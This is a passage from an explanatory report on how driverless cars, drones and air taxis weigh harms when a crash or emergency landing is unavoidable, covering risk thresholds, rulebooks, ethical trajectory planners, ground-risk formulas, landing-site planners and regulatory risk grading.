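The rule works badly near the threshold. Suppose one site has a risk of exactly 1.00 in a million and would wreck the drone, while another has a risk of 1.01 in a million and would save it. The rule requires wrecking the drone to reduce the risk by 1 in 100 million, which is the same bad trade-off that the strict ranking made at the lake. Just below the threshold, the rule errs in the opposite direction. It treats 0.99 in a million and 0.10 in a million as equal, so it would allow almost ten times the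 risk to save a five-dollar propeller. Even at $13 million per life, avoiding that extra risk is worth more than $11.

Errors in the estimates make this worse, because a small error can move a site across the threshold, and an operator with an expensive drone would prefer estimates just below it.

It is tempting to replace the fixed line with a margin, so that two options count as equal whenever their risks are close. The FAA's guide to rocket aborts does something similar when it disregards reductions in risk of less than a factor of two. As a general rule for choosing among several sites, though, a margin can go round in a circle. Suppose a drone can reach:

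- a pond, with a risk of 1.0 in a million, which would destroy it;
- a hedge, with a risk of 1.8 in a million, which would damage it;
- a field, with a risk of 3.2 in a million, which would leave it intact.

The hedge beats the pond, because the risks are within a factor of two and the drone survives. The field beats the hedge for the same reason. But the pond beats the field, because 3.2 is more than twice 1.0. The drone's landing site would then depend on the order in which the software compared the sites. A fixed threshold can't cause this, because each site's score doesn't depend on the alternatives.

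Another solution is to make the weight on human life rise steeply as the risk approaches the limit. This removes the sudden change at the limit, but it again requires deciding how much other loss would justify a given risk to life.

The rule also reverts to an ordinary strict ranking when every option is above the threshold, which may well be the case after a serious failure.

### Rulebooks

Vehicles have many rules to follow, and their designers may not know how to rank some of them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the driverless-car company nuTonomy used to handle this problem. A rule here is a formula that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between some of them. Two rules can have equal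 rank, or no order at all.

The rules measure degrees of violation because a car sometimes has to break one. For collisions with people, the paper suggests measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone will at least slow down as much as possible. No outcome is forbidden, because the car has to pick one even if all of them are terrible.

Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. The paper illustrates this with a car that meets an obstacle and has four possible paths.

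| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The top rule is to avoid a blocked path, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle rank between these two, and neither ranks above the other. Path a is the worst because it is the only one that breaks the top rule. Path c is better than path d because it is shorter and otherwise the same.

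Neither path b nor path c is at least as good as the other, so they can't be ranked. Path b passes too close but stays in the lane, while path c leaves the lane but keeps enough distance. In each case, no rule higher than the broken one favours the path that breaks it.

The rulebook leaves that choice to whoever builds the car. They can rank one rule above the other. If staying in the lane comes first, the car takes path b, and if clearance comes first, it takes path c. They can also give the two rules equal rank and combine them into one score, such as a weighted sum, or add a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already had. A regulator could therefore fix a few priorities and let manufacturers set the rest. The method also allows weighted trade-offs within a rank while keeping the order between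 ranks strict.

The same approach applies to the robotaxi with failed brakes, which must either hit the barrier or roll over the crossing. If harm to occupants and harm to bystanders are both top-level rules with no order between them, neither option is better, even if the passenger has a 1% chance of dying at the barrier and the pedestrian a 90% chance on the crossing. This is because the size of each harm isn't compared across unranked rules. The car has to steer somewhere, so the manufacturer must complete the rulebook. It can put one rule above the other, which gives one of the two strict orders discussed earlier, or add the harms together, which counts everyone equally.

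#### A crash the car cannot avoid

Censi and colleagues tested two orderings on the planning software for a Renault Zoe. They made the software respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one of them coming the wrong way in the car's own lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop and a crash was certain.

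When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved away from a wrong-way vehicle into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle.

The second ordering protects a driver who has done nothing wrong from a car that swerves into them, but it ranks fault above the severity of the crash. A car that followed it strictly would accept a fatal collision that was someone else's fault rather than scratch a bumper and be at fault itself. A manufacturer might favor this ordering to avoid lawsuits, which is the wrong reason to choose it.

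#### Newer rulebooks

The original method compares outcomes after they have happened, but a car choosing a path has only probabilities. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold, using the same formula for excess risk as above. The measure can be the expected violation, the worst case, or the average of the worst few per cent of cases. The paper proves that the resulting preferences are never circular.

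Its main example is a car driving at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. Whatever the car does, there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone steps into the road. Slowing gently raises this to 1 in 100, because some people take it as an invitation to cross. Braking hard raises it to 1 in 50, but the car then stops in time. The car could also avoid a collision by keeping its speed and moving a metre out of its lane.

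In the paper, a collision's severity is the square of the car's speed on impact. A crash at full speed scores 225 and one after gentle slowing scores 175. Multiplying each score by the probability of that crash gives an expected harm of 0.225 for driving on and 1.75 for slowing gently. Slowing gently therefore makes a crash less severe but raises the expected harm almost eightfold.

Avoiding collisions is the top rule throughout, but the car's choice depends on the threshold. If the rule allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the car drives on. If it allows slightly less, the car brakes to a halt or moves over, depending on how far it may leave its lane. If the rule is based only on the worst case and allows a score of 200, slowing gently is best. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best for everyone. The example also shows the danger of a loose threshold. A car that drives on accepts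 a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone at 54 km/h, a risk it could have avoided by crossing a line by a metre.

A failing vehicle also has little time to calculate. Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) offers an algorithm that works through the rules in order. If some plans meet a rule's threshold, the algorithm keeps all of them, and if none does, it looks for those with the least risk. Whenever time runs out, it returns a plan and a guaranteed limit on how far that plan falls short of the best. The guarantee requires a known bound on how fast the risk can change as the plan changes, and that bound may be wrong after a fault. The paper tests the algorithm on an artificial problem and a simulated motorway merge.

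Other work looks at how to use rulebooks in practice. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) uses them to search for a route through a network, and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses them to control a car in real time. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios with prioritised rules, points out that a fault can change the priorities. A car with weak brakes has to keep a greater distance from others, so its precautionary rules become more important. Designers may therefore need to order the rules differently for a damaged car.

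### The ethical trajectory planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp take a different approach in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023). Their software estimates the risk to each road user and combines several moral principles in one formula. At each time step, it generates many possible paths, estimates their risks, and selects the best-scoring path among the most acceptable ones.

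A road user's risk is the expected harm to that person from a collision. The probability of the collision comes from a neural network that predicts where everyone will be. The harm, *H*, is a number between 0 and 1:

*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*ₐ))

Here Δ*v* is the sudden change in that road user's speed, *c*ₐ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit, and the other constants come from US crash records. The team fitted separate constants for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The formula excludes age, sex and property damage.

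Calculating the change in speed separately for each party avoids the problem with delta-V described in the previous section. When the two-tonne car hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, its speed hardly changes, but hers changes by about 29 km/h.

The planner then applies five principles:

| Principle | How the planner applies it |
|---|---|
| Least total risk | Adds the average of all road users' risks to the cost |
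| Equal treatment | Adds the average gap between each pair of road users' risks |
| Priority for the worst-off | Adds the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | Counts the risk to a road user less if that person created the danger, but never ignores it |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Rejects a path above a set risk if an acceptable one exists |

The first four form a weighted sum, and the last is a threshold. The planner weighs risk against comfort and progress as long as an acceptable path exists. In an emergency where none does, it considers only risk, so safety takes strict priority.

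The responsibility principle covers more than breaking traffic rules. Under it, motor vehicles carry a small share of responsibility however well they are driven, because their mass and speed create most of the danger on the road. This resembles the argument that the failing vehicle is itself the threat. The principle also has the weakness discussed earlier, that software can't easily tell a reckless pedestrian from one running for his life. The paper acknowledges this example.

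#### Why a plain sum is not enough

A rule that minimises only total risk can put nearly all of it on one person. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) objects that in some situations this comes close to targeting one road user to save the rest. It proposes multiplying each person's expected harm by a measure of disparity, so that very unequal outcomes are penalised disproportionately more.

Geisslinger and colleagues use the equality principle instead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one path gives each of three road users a risk of 0.010, and another gives a cyclist 0.028 and the other two none. The second path has the lower total risk, 0.028 against 0.030, so a planner that minimized only the total would choose it. But the average difference in risk between pairs of road users is zero on the first path and about 0.019 on the second. If the planner adds this difference to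 the average risk per person, with equal weight, the scores are 0.010 and 0.028, and it chooses the first path because its score is lower.

But this formula can also reject a path that is better for one person and worse for nobody. Suppose all three road users face a risk of 0.012, and another path would lower one person's risk to 0.002 without affecting the other two. The average risk falls from 0.012 to about 0.009, but the average gap rises from zero to about 0.007. Their sum rises to about 0.015, so the planner rejects the path. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Giving equality at most half the weight of total risk prevents the problem, because lowering one person's risk then never raises the weighted sum of these two terms. The paper's simulations gave all the principles equal weight.

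### Simulations and later tests

Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group, because most others were near zero. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk.

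The simulated crashes are less convincing because total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The similarity matters because the favourable result is based on the same risk formula that the planner was minimising. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the team left out the responsibility principle. In 2023 the Technical University of Munich planned to test the software on a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

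Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same cost terms, except responsibility, to train driving software by trial and error. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. Their main system had to keep its total ethical cost below a set limit. With the strictest limit, the average risk to others was 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a version that counted only risk to the car and 0.398 for one with no risk term. The strictest limit also produced the lowest risk to the car. However, results varied so much between scenarios that the difference between the main system and the version that counted only risk to the car is uncertain. With the loosest limit, the main system was slightly less safe for the car than that version.

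They also tried replacing the limit with a weighted trade-off, by subtracting the ethical cost from the software's reward. The average risk to others was then 0.158, more than twice the risk under the strictest limit. This is some evidence in favour of limits, though a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticises Geisslinger's planner for estimating everything from the car's point of view. The car may easily detect a cyclist in its path who has no idea what the car is about to do. The paper also says the planner ignores differences in severity. This criticism is weaker and seems unfair, because the planner's harm formula treats a pedestrian and a car very differently.

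The paper's planner ran in 683 simulated scenarios. Minimising everyone's risk instead of only the car's raised the car's risk by about 7 to 9% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8 to 22%. Minimising only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer. This is a practical argument against putting bystanders strictly first in ordinary driving. However, none of the simulated cars had a fault, and the researchers set the uncertainty about other road users by hand.

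The same paper reports a 2023 objection by Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo that Geisslinger's team took some of the principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. For example, the priority for the worst-off considers the greatest possible harm regardless of its probability, so it can favour a likely broken leg over a remote chance of death, even when that choice carries the higher total risk. A weighted sum always produces an answer in such a conflict, but the answer depends on weights that the principles don't supply.

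### Who should set the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open. They want a social consensus among all road users, but they also suggest that countries, cultures or even individual users might choose their own. The problem with letting users choose is that pedestrians would bear part of the result of a choice made by the car's owner or passenger. In the EU, a setting that put passengers above people outside the car would also be illegal.

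Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not settle the important priorities. They want rules for safety and liability to be set nationally or globally after public debate, and manufacturers to decide the rest. This division is realistic because most rules are minor. nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules, and the team estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

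Regulators may find thresholds easier to set than weights. US launch rules already limit the expected casualties from a rocket without putting a dollar value on a life, and an agency can defend a limit in public more easily than a price. But the agency would also have to specify how to estimate the risk, or each company would use the method that gave the lowest figure.

A regulator could also test the software's choices by giving every manufacturer the same cases, such as the lake against the car park and the lake against the playground, and seeing where each drone lands. Software that wrecks the drone in the first case wastes money, but software that lands by the playground in the second should not be allowed to fly a drone. The test would work whatever form of rule the manufacturer had used, even if nobody outside the company could read its weights.

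## Choosing where a failing aircraft comes down

A test with a lake, a car park and a playground gives the software three landing sites and the risk at each. When a real drone loses a motor, its software has only seconds to estimate where the drone can still land, what is there and how many people it could hurt. An error in any of these estimates can matter more than the ranking the software then applies.

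### Six steps from the fault to the ground

The systems in this section divide the work in roughly the same way, though few of them cover every step.

1. *Diagnose the failure.* The software compares thrust, speed and attitude with their expected ranges to find out what has stopped working.
2. *Compute the reachable area.* This depends on height, remaining energy and which controls still respond.
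3. *List candidate sites.* They can come from a stored map, from the aircraft's own sensors, or from both.
4. *Score the sites.* This is where the priority ordering, or the set of weights, comes in.
5. *Plan a path.* The route also puts people at risk, because the aircraft may not complete it.
6. *Check again near the ground.* Someone may have walked onto the site in the meantime.

Di Donato and Atkins (2017), in *Evaluating Risk to People and Property for Aircraft Emergency Landing Planning*, explain why an emergency landing system needs both maps and sensors. The safest site may be behind the aircraft or hidden from its cameras by a building, and a map can't show whether people are on a football pitch at the time. In their design, the software first decides whether the aircraft should land where it is or fly to a stored site. It tracks the remaining energy so that the aircraft doesn't run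 out while the software is still searching.

The diagnosis determines the shape of the reachable area. Poissant, Castano and Xu (2020), in *Mitigation of Ground Impact Hazard for Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operations*, model a small fixed-wing drone that has lost its engine. After turning towards a site, it can glide a distance of

*D* = (*h* − Δ*h*) × *v*/*v*ₛ

where *h* is its height, Δ*h* the height it loses in the turn, *v* its airspeed and *v*ₛ the rate at which it sinks. If a drone at 100 metres loses 30 metres in the turn and then flies ten metres forward for each metre it sinks, it can reach a site 700 metres away.

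The drone can reach most points within a rough circle when all its control surfaces are working. If its ailerons, the surfaces that roll it into a turn, jam near their neutral position, it can only fly straight ahead, so it can reach only points along a line. Software that did not detect the jam would choose from hundreds of sites that the drone could not reach.

The model assumes still air, which is a large simplification. The 700-metre glide takes 35 seconds at 20 metres per second, so a headwind of 8 metres per second would shorten it by 280 metres.

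### The ground-risk formula

Once an aircraft is certain to come down, the standard estimate of the harm to people below multiplies four numbers:

expected deaths = *ρ* × *A* × *P* × *S*

Here *ρ* is the number of people per square metre and *A* is the lethal area, the patch of ground where the crash could kill someone. *P* is the chance that a person dies if hit, and *S* is the share of people without shelter. Engineers also multiply by the chance of a crash in each hour to get deaths per flight hour, but that factor no longer matters once the drone has failed.

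Take a district with 4,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.004 per square metre. The drone has a lethal area of 10 square metres, a person it hits has a 0.3 chance of dying, and half the people are indoors:

0.004 × 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.006 expected deaths

In an open park with 100 people per square kilometre, all of them unsheltered, the result is

0.0001 × 10 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.0003 expected deaths

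The park is twenty times safer, even though it has forty times fewer people, because nobody there has a roof overhead.

The lethal area depends on the angle of descent, because an aircraft in a shallow glide sweeps across more ground at head height. *Risk-aware Emergency Landing Planning for Gliding Aircraft Model in Urban Environments* (Sláma, Herynek and Faigl, 2023) gives a formula that accounts for this. For an aircraft with a radius of 5.5 metres and a person 1.75 metres tall, the lethal area is about 300 square metres at a glide angle of 6 degrees and about 126 at 45 degrees. Shelter depends on the aircraft as well as the building, since a roof that stops a small drone may not stop a light aeroplane.

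The density is probably the least reliable number. If a crowd gathers in the park for a concert, with one person for every four square metres, the expected deaths rise from 0.0003 to 0.75. The park, which looked twenty times safer than the streets, is then 125 times more dangerous. A population map based on where people sleep would not show the crowd.

### Scoring people, property and the drone

The formula covers only deaths on the ground. Di Donato and Atkins give each site separate scores for risk to people, risk to property, risk to the vehicle and the size of the landing area, then add them with weights:

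*R* = *W*ₕ*R*ₕ + *W*ₚ*R*ₚ + *W*ᵥ*R*ᵥ + *W*ₐ*R*ₐ

The subscripts stand for humans, property, vehicle and area. Each of the first three risks is low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1), depending on the type of land and the time of day. The size score runs from 0 for the largest fifth of sites to 1 for the smallest. In a case study of Milan, all four weights are 0.25. The paper presents these values as examples and leaves acceptable levels of risk to discussion with the people affected.

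A sports ground during the day scores high for risk to people and low for risk to property and the vehicle. Water scores high for risk to the vehicle, because landing there would probably ruin it, and low for risk to people and property. If the two sites are the same size, equal weights produce a tie. The table below keeps the property and size weights at 0.25, leaves out the identical size score, and changes only the weights for people and the vehicle.

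| Weight on people | Weight on vehicle | Sports ground | Water | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Tie |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Water |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | Sports ground |

This is the same choice as the one between the lake and the playground, but with no explicit value placed on a life. An operator who increased the weight given to protecting the drone would send it towards the players, and the setting would look like an ordinary engineering parameter. Even with equal weights, the drone would head for the sports ground if that area were one size band larger than the water.

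The three-step scale adds to the problem because it gives the same score of 1 to a pitch with 22 players, a stadium with 60,000 spectators and the loss of one drone. A limit on expected deaths would work better here, since it would exclude the stadium before the software factored in the loss of the drone.

#### What mobile phones add

Phone activity gives some idea of where people are at a given time, which census figures on where they live do not show. Di Donato and Atkins used records that Telecom Italia released of calls and text messages made in Milan during November and December 2013. The data are divided into ten-minute intervals and cover 10,000 squares, each 235 metres across.

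People use their phones less at night, so the method blends the two sources:

estimated share of people = (1 − *r*) × census share + *r* × phone share

The factor *r* is the city's current phone activity divided by its usual daily peak, capped at 1. If a business district has 2% of the residents and 10% of the phone activity, its estimated share is 2.8% when *r* is 0.1 and 9.2% when *r* is 0.9.

In the case study, a drone fails over central Milan on a Friday. If it fails at 6 a.m., when the centre is quiet, it flies across the centre to a cleared building site. If it fails at 9 a.m., when the centre is crowded, it flies south to a farm field, which has a worse site score but is reached by a less populated route.

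The software also checks for unusual crowds, raising the risk to people at sites in a square by one step if phone activity there is more than twice its normal level for that time. This detected crowds around the San Siro stadium before and after matches. During a match between Milan's two big clubs, however, phone activity hardly stood out, presumably because people were watching the game. A drone relying on live phone data would therefore have had the least warning when the stadium was fullest. The paper suggests loading planned events before the flight, and a list of fixtures does seem more dependable than phone data in this case.

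### A better site or a shorter flight

The emptiest site may be too far away for a damaged aircraft to reach. Di Donato and Atkins use one weight to balance the risk along the route against the risk at the site. They recommend favouring nearby sites when energy is low, and the best site when the failure affects the wing flaps, which matter most during landing.

Castagno, Ochoa and Atkins (2018), in *Comprehensive Risk-based Planning for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Rooftop Landing*, make the same trade for small multi-rotor drones and add flat roofs to the list of sites. Their planner minimises

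0.6 × site risk + 0.4 × path risk/200

where path risk is the length of the route in metres plus a penalty for passing close to obstacles. An extra 100 metres of clear flight adds 0.2 to the total, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the site risk by more than a third of the full scale.

Planning a detailed route to every site would take too long, so the planner first ranks the sites by straight-line distance and then works out full routes to the best four. In simulations of Witten, a German town, it could choose from 3,492 sites, about 70% of them buildings. It chose the same site as an exhaustive search in all six prepared scenarios and all 100 random ones, and path planning took about 0.3 seconds on average. In the two scenarios without good open ground nearby, it chose flat roofs.

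These tests show that the shortcut finds the site with the best score, but not that the score is sensible. Terrain, meaning danger to the drone, accounts for half of the site risk, and people and property account for a quarter each. For two sites of equal size, an empty lake gets 0.25 for being water, while grass gets nothing for terrain and at most 0.25 for people. On site risk alone, the planner would never prefer the lake, however crowded the grass was. The path term doesn't correct this, because it counts obstacles in the drone's way but not people under the route.

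#### How urgency changes the choice

A drone with a weak battery has more time than one whose motor is on fire. Gomez and la Cour-Harbo (2021), in *Emergency Landing Decision Method for Unmanned Aircraft*, include this directly in the cost of each site:

*J* = e^(−*μ*) × *α*(1 − *λ*)²/*a* + e^(*μ*) × (1 − *α*)*R*²/*b*

Here *μ* is the urgency, *λ* is the software's confidence that the site is safe, and *R* is the distance to the site divided by the sum of the distances to all the sites on the list. The setting *α*, normally 0.5, represents how robust the aircraft is. The authors derived the constants *a* and *b*, about 0.76 and 0.24, from pairs of situations that they judged from experience to be equally bad. As urgency rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so distance matters more relative to safety.

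For example, suppose a drone has found ten landing sites whose distances add up to 2,000 metres. One is 300 metres away with a confidence of 0.95, and another is 100 metres away with a confidence of 0.5. The drone picks the site with the lower score. With no urgency, the scores are about 0.05 and 0.17, so it flies to the safer site. At an urgency of 2, they are 0.34 and 0.06, so it flies to the nearer one.

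This is reasonable, since a drone that falls on the way to a good site lands somewhere nobody has checked. But dividing by the total distance means that, oddly, sites the drone would not use can change its choice. If it had found only those two sites, their costs with no urgency would be 1.16 and 0.29, and it would choose the nearer, less safe one. Finding eight more sites reverses that choice. Dividing by a fixed distance, as the rooftop planner does, avoids this.

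#### Other aircraft on the way down

*Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) also considers the danger to other air traffic. In its simulations, an aircraft gets into difficulty near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, between the arrival and departure corridors. The planner measures exposure in seconds weighted by risk, so one second in the riskiest airspace counts as much as two seconds where the risk is half as high. In the case most favourable to the planner, its route scored 0.04 seconds, compared with 79.8 for a simple path of arcs and straight lines. In the least favourable case, its route scored 39.6 seconds and the simple path scored 11.8, so software could compute both routes and use the better one.

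### How much site selection reduces casualties

Poissant and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, combined most of these steps in one module and tested it in simulation. When the module detects a fault, it computes where the drone can glide, looks up the population there and steers towards the point with the fewest expected deaths. If the drone can still reach its starting point or its destination, it goes there instead. The module responded in 0.03 seconds on average.

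The simulated drone weighed 1.2 kg and flew near the university's campus. The team induced four kinds of fault at six times each, for a total of 24 runs. On average, the module cut expected deaths from 23.598 to 0.584 per 100,000 flight hours, a fall of 97.5%. Poissant, Castano and Xu (2018), in *Ground Impact and Hazard Mitigation for Safer UAV Flight Response*, had reported that a simpler version cut expected deaths by 20.396 per 100,000 flight hours, or 96%.

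The unit matters, because a reduction of 23 deaths per flight hour would be absurd. The totals assume that the drone fails 2.17 times per 100 flight hours. Dividing them by that rate gives about 0.011 expected deaths per crash without the module and 0.0003 with it, which is about the same as for the quiet park in the worked example.

The results were less impressive when failures were random. In 300 further runs with engine failure only, the module lowered expected deaths per 100,000 flight hours from 97.18 to 24.86 near crowded areas, but only from 28.05 to 23.36 in sparsely populated ones. This difference makes sense because choosing a site helps most when some sites are much safer than others.

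The paper gives the average reduction as 41.97%, which is the mean of three percentages, one of them for the combined results. Its average death rates, 60.83 and 23.99, imply a reduction of about 61%. Both figures are well below 97.5%.

The percentages are also more trustworthy than the death rates. The paper lists a lethal area of 77.75 square metres, but its own formula and dimensions give about 21. That error would mostly cancel out when comparing results with and without the module. However, the population map was artificial, and its blocks of dense population next to nearly empty ground favour a module that searches for gaps.

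How much the module helped also depended on the type of fault. In one run with jammed ailerons, expected deaths were 0.5 per 100,000 flight hours with or without it, because there was no safer place to come down along the line the drone could still fly.

#### Loss of thrust over Prague

Sláma and colleagues worked on a larger aircraft, a Cessna 172 that loses thrust over the centre of Prague. Their method does most of the calculation before the flight:

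1. It selects between 10 and 75 possible landing sites with low risk to people below, and adds three airports, which it treats as having no risk.
2. It fills the air above a 5 by 5 kilometre area with a grid of points and gives each point several possible headings.
3. Starting from the lowest layer, it works upwards and records the least risky site within gliding distance of each point.
4. When the engine stops, the software looks up the nearest points and follows the stored route down.

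A look-up took about 1.6 seconds, but the calculation to prepare the most detailed maps was still running after more than 23 hours, when the team stopped it.

The coarseness of the grid had a large effect. From one position, the method found a landing with 0.013 expected casualties when it searched 8 headings and 50 or more sites. With 16 headings the figure fell to 0.003, and with 32 it fell to zero because the search found a reachable airport that the coarser searches had missed. With a coarser grid, the aircraft would have come down in the city unnecessarily, even if the method had ranked harms perfectly.

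The map's population figures are also set in advance. They would not include the people at a market or demonstration that began an hour before the failure.

### Checking again near the ground

Most of these planners work from maps, so the aircraft needs a way to check the site before touching down. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García et al., 2025) describes a system that uses only a downward-facing camera. A neural network assigns each pixel a label such as grass, pavement, vehicle or person, and the software converts the labels into risks from 0 for grass to 4 for people and vehicles.

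The software also keeps the highest risk recorded at each spot, so a road stays marked as dangerous after a car drives away, since another may follow. The drone then heads for a point that is both low-risk and close. It descends only while that point stays beneath it, and pauses if the point moves.

The team tested this on real aerial video of four city scenes, with a simulated drone moving through the recordings and 100 trials for each setting. In moving scenes, 90% to 100% of landings had no people, vehicles or other hazards within half a metre, compared with 45% to 66% for randomly chosen landing points. Random points are an easy comparison to beat, and half a metre is a very small margin. In the hardest scene, 20% of landings had a hazard within one metre.

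The same kind of network steered the drone and graded most of the landings, so the grading could have repeated the steering's mistakes. A check against hand-labelled video gave the same 98% success rate, which is reassuring, but only for that one recording. Time is a bigger concern, because the careful landings took 15 to 17 seconds in moving scenes, compared with 6 or 7 for the random ones, and a drone that can't hold its height may not have that long. None of the tests involved a real flight, and certifying such a detector is a separate problem.

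#### Language models as landing advisers

Software can find a flat, empty surface in a camera image without identifying it as a school playground that will soon fill with children. Several teams have therefore tried multimodal language models, which process images as well as text. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a model rank up to five flat surfaces seen by a simulated drone's camera, then check the site again before the descent, because pedestrians or traffic might have moved onto it while the drone was flying there.

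In *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model satellite images, map labels such as schools and petrol stations, and details such as the time of day. For each of 200 questions, human annotators had marked the best and worst of four landing sites. The model classed both correctly in 67% to 68% of cases, and rejected the best site or accepted the worst in 8% to 11%. Without the map labels, it classed both correctly in 40% to 44% of cases and made one of those errors in 27% to 28%, so much of its accuracy depended on information about what each place was used for.

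The error rate combines two very different mistakes. Rejecting the best site may only mean using the second best, but accepting the worst could mean landing in a crowd, so a test for real use should count them separately. Newer models have replaced those in both studies and may do better, but a drone would still need a model that can run on board or a radio link that survives the failure.

### How regulators grade ground risk before a flight

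Regulators mostly act before a fault occurs, by limiting what an unreliable drone may fly over. In *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations*, Gao, Clarke and colleagues (2023) show how this could be done in detail. They combine models of failure, recovery, impact and harm with data on buildings and people to map exclusion zones above central Chicago. A drone that avoids these zones keeps the risk to people below an agreed level without recalculating it for every route.

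The method that many regulators use is simpler. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, comes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. JARUS published version 2.5 in 2024, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, adopted it in 2025. An operator starts with the drone's size and top speed and the highest population density in the area where it might come down. Together these give a ground-risk class:

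| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, except people taking part | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 50,000 or more | 7 | 8 | Not covered |

Each row for populated areas represents roughly ten times as many people as the row above it. The table is effectively a coarse version of the ground-risk formula that uses the drone's size and speed instead of a calculated lethal area. A three-metre drone gets class 6 over the district with 4,000 people per square kilometre and class 5 over the park with 100.

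The operator can then lower the class by showing that something reduces the risk:

- *Shelter* earns one or two classes if most people are indoors and the drone would not break through a roof.
- *Restrictions on time and place* earn one or two if fewer people are present than the population map suggests, as in a business district at night.
- *Watching the ground* earns one if the crew can see people below and steer away from them.
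- *A softer impact* earns one or two. A parachute is the usual example.

Larger credits need stronger evidence. If the three-metre drone earned a credit of one class for shelter and another for a parachute, its class would fall from 6 to 4. The final class, together with the risk of meeting other aircraft, determines how much proof of reliability the operator must provide. A flight with a final class above 7 falls outside the method and needs the stricter certification that applies to larger aircraft.

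At this stage, SORA counts only people on the ground rather than ranking harms. It gives no weight to the drone, which is right for an aircraft with nobody aboard. However, none of its credits is specifically for software that picks a good emergency site. An operator gets more credit for a parachute than for a planner like the Maryland module, even where the planner would save more lives. This may be because a regulator can drop-test a parachute, whereas a planner's benefit depends on the city it is used over.

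### Air taxis

SORA doesn't cover aircraft that carry people, and most of the planners above don't consider them either. A drone planner's score for the vehicle represents financial loss, but in an air taxi the same score would largely reflect whether the passengers survive. The rooftop planner bases half of a site's risk on terrain, which is hard to justify for a parcel drone but could be reasonable with four people aboard. Software that runs on both kinds of aircraft would need to account for which one it was flying and whether it was carrying passengers.

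Often the same site suits everybody, because flat, empty ground is safer for both passengers and people below. Their interests conflict when the choice is between water, trees or rough ground, which are usually empty but dangerous to land on, and roads or squares, which are smooth but full of people.

The following example uses invented figures. An air taxi with four passengers loses power over a city and can reach three places. Its lethal area is 150 square metres, everyone on the ground is in the open, and anyone it hits has a 0.5 chance of dying.

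| Landing site | Expected deaths aboard | Expected deaths below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.601 |
| Supermarket car park | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Wide shopping street | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

An aircraft that puts its occupants first would land on the shopping street, where each passenger has only a 1% chance of dying but the landing would probably kill someone on the ground. Putting bystanders first would mean landing in the river, where each passenger has a 15% chance of dying. If everyone counts equally, the best choice is the car park, and it remains so until each bystander counts for more than about three occupants.

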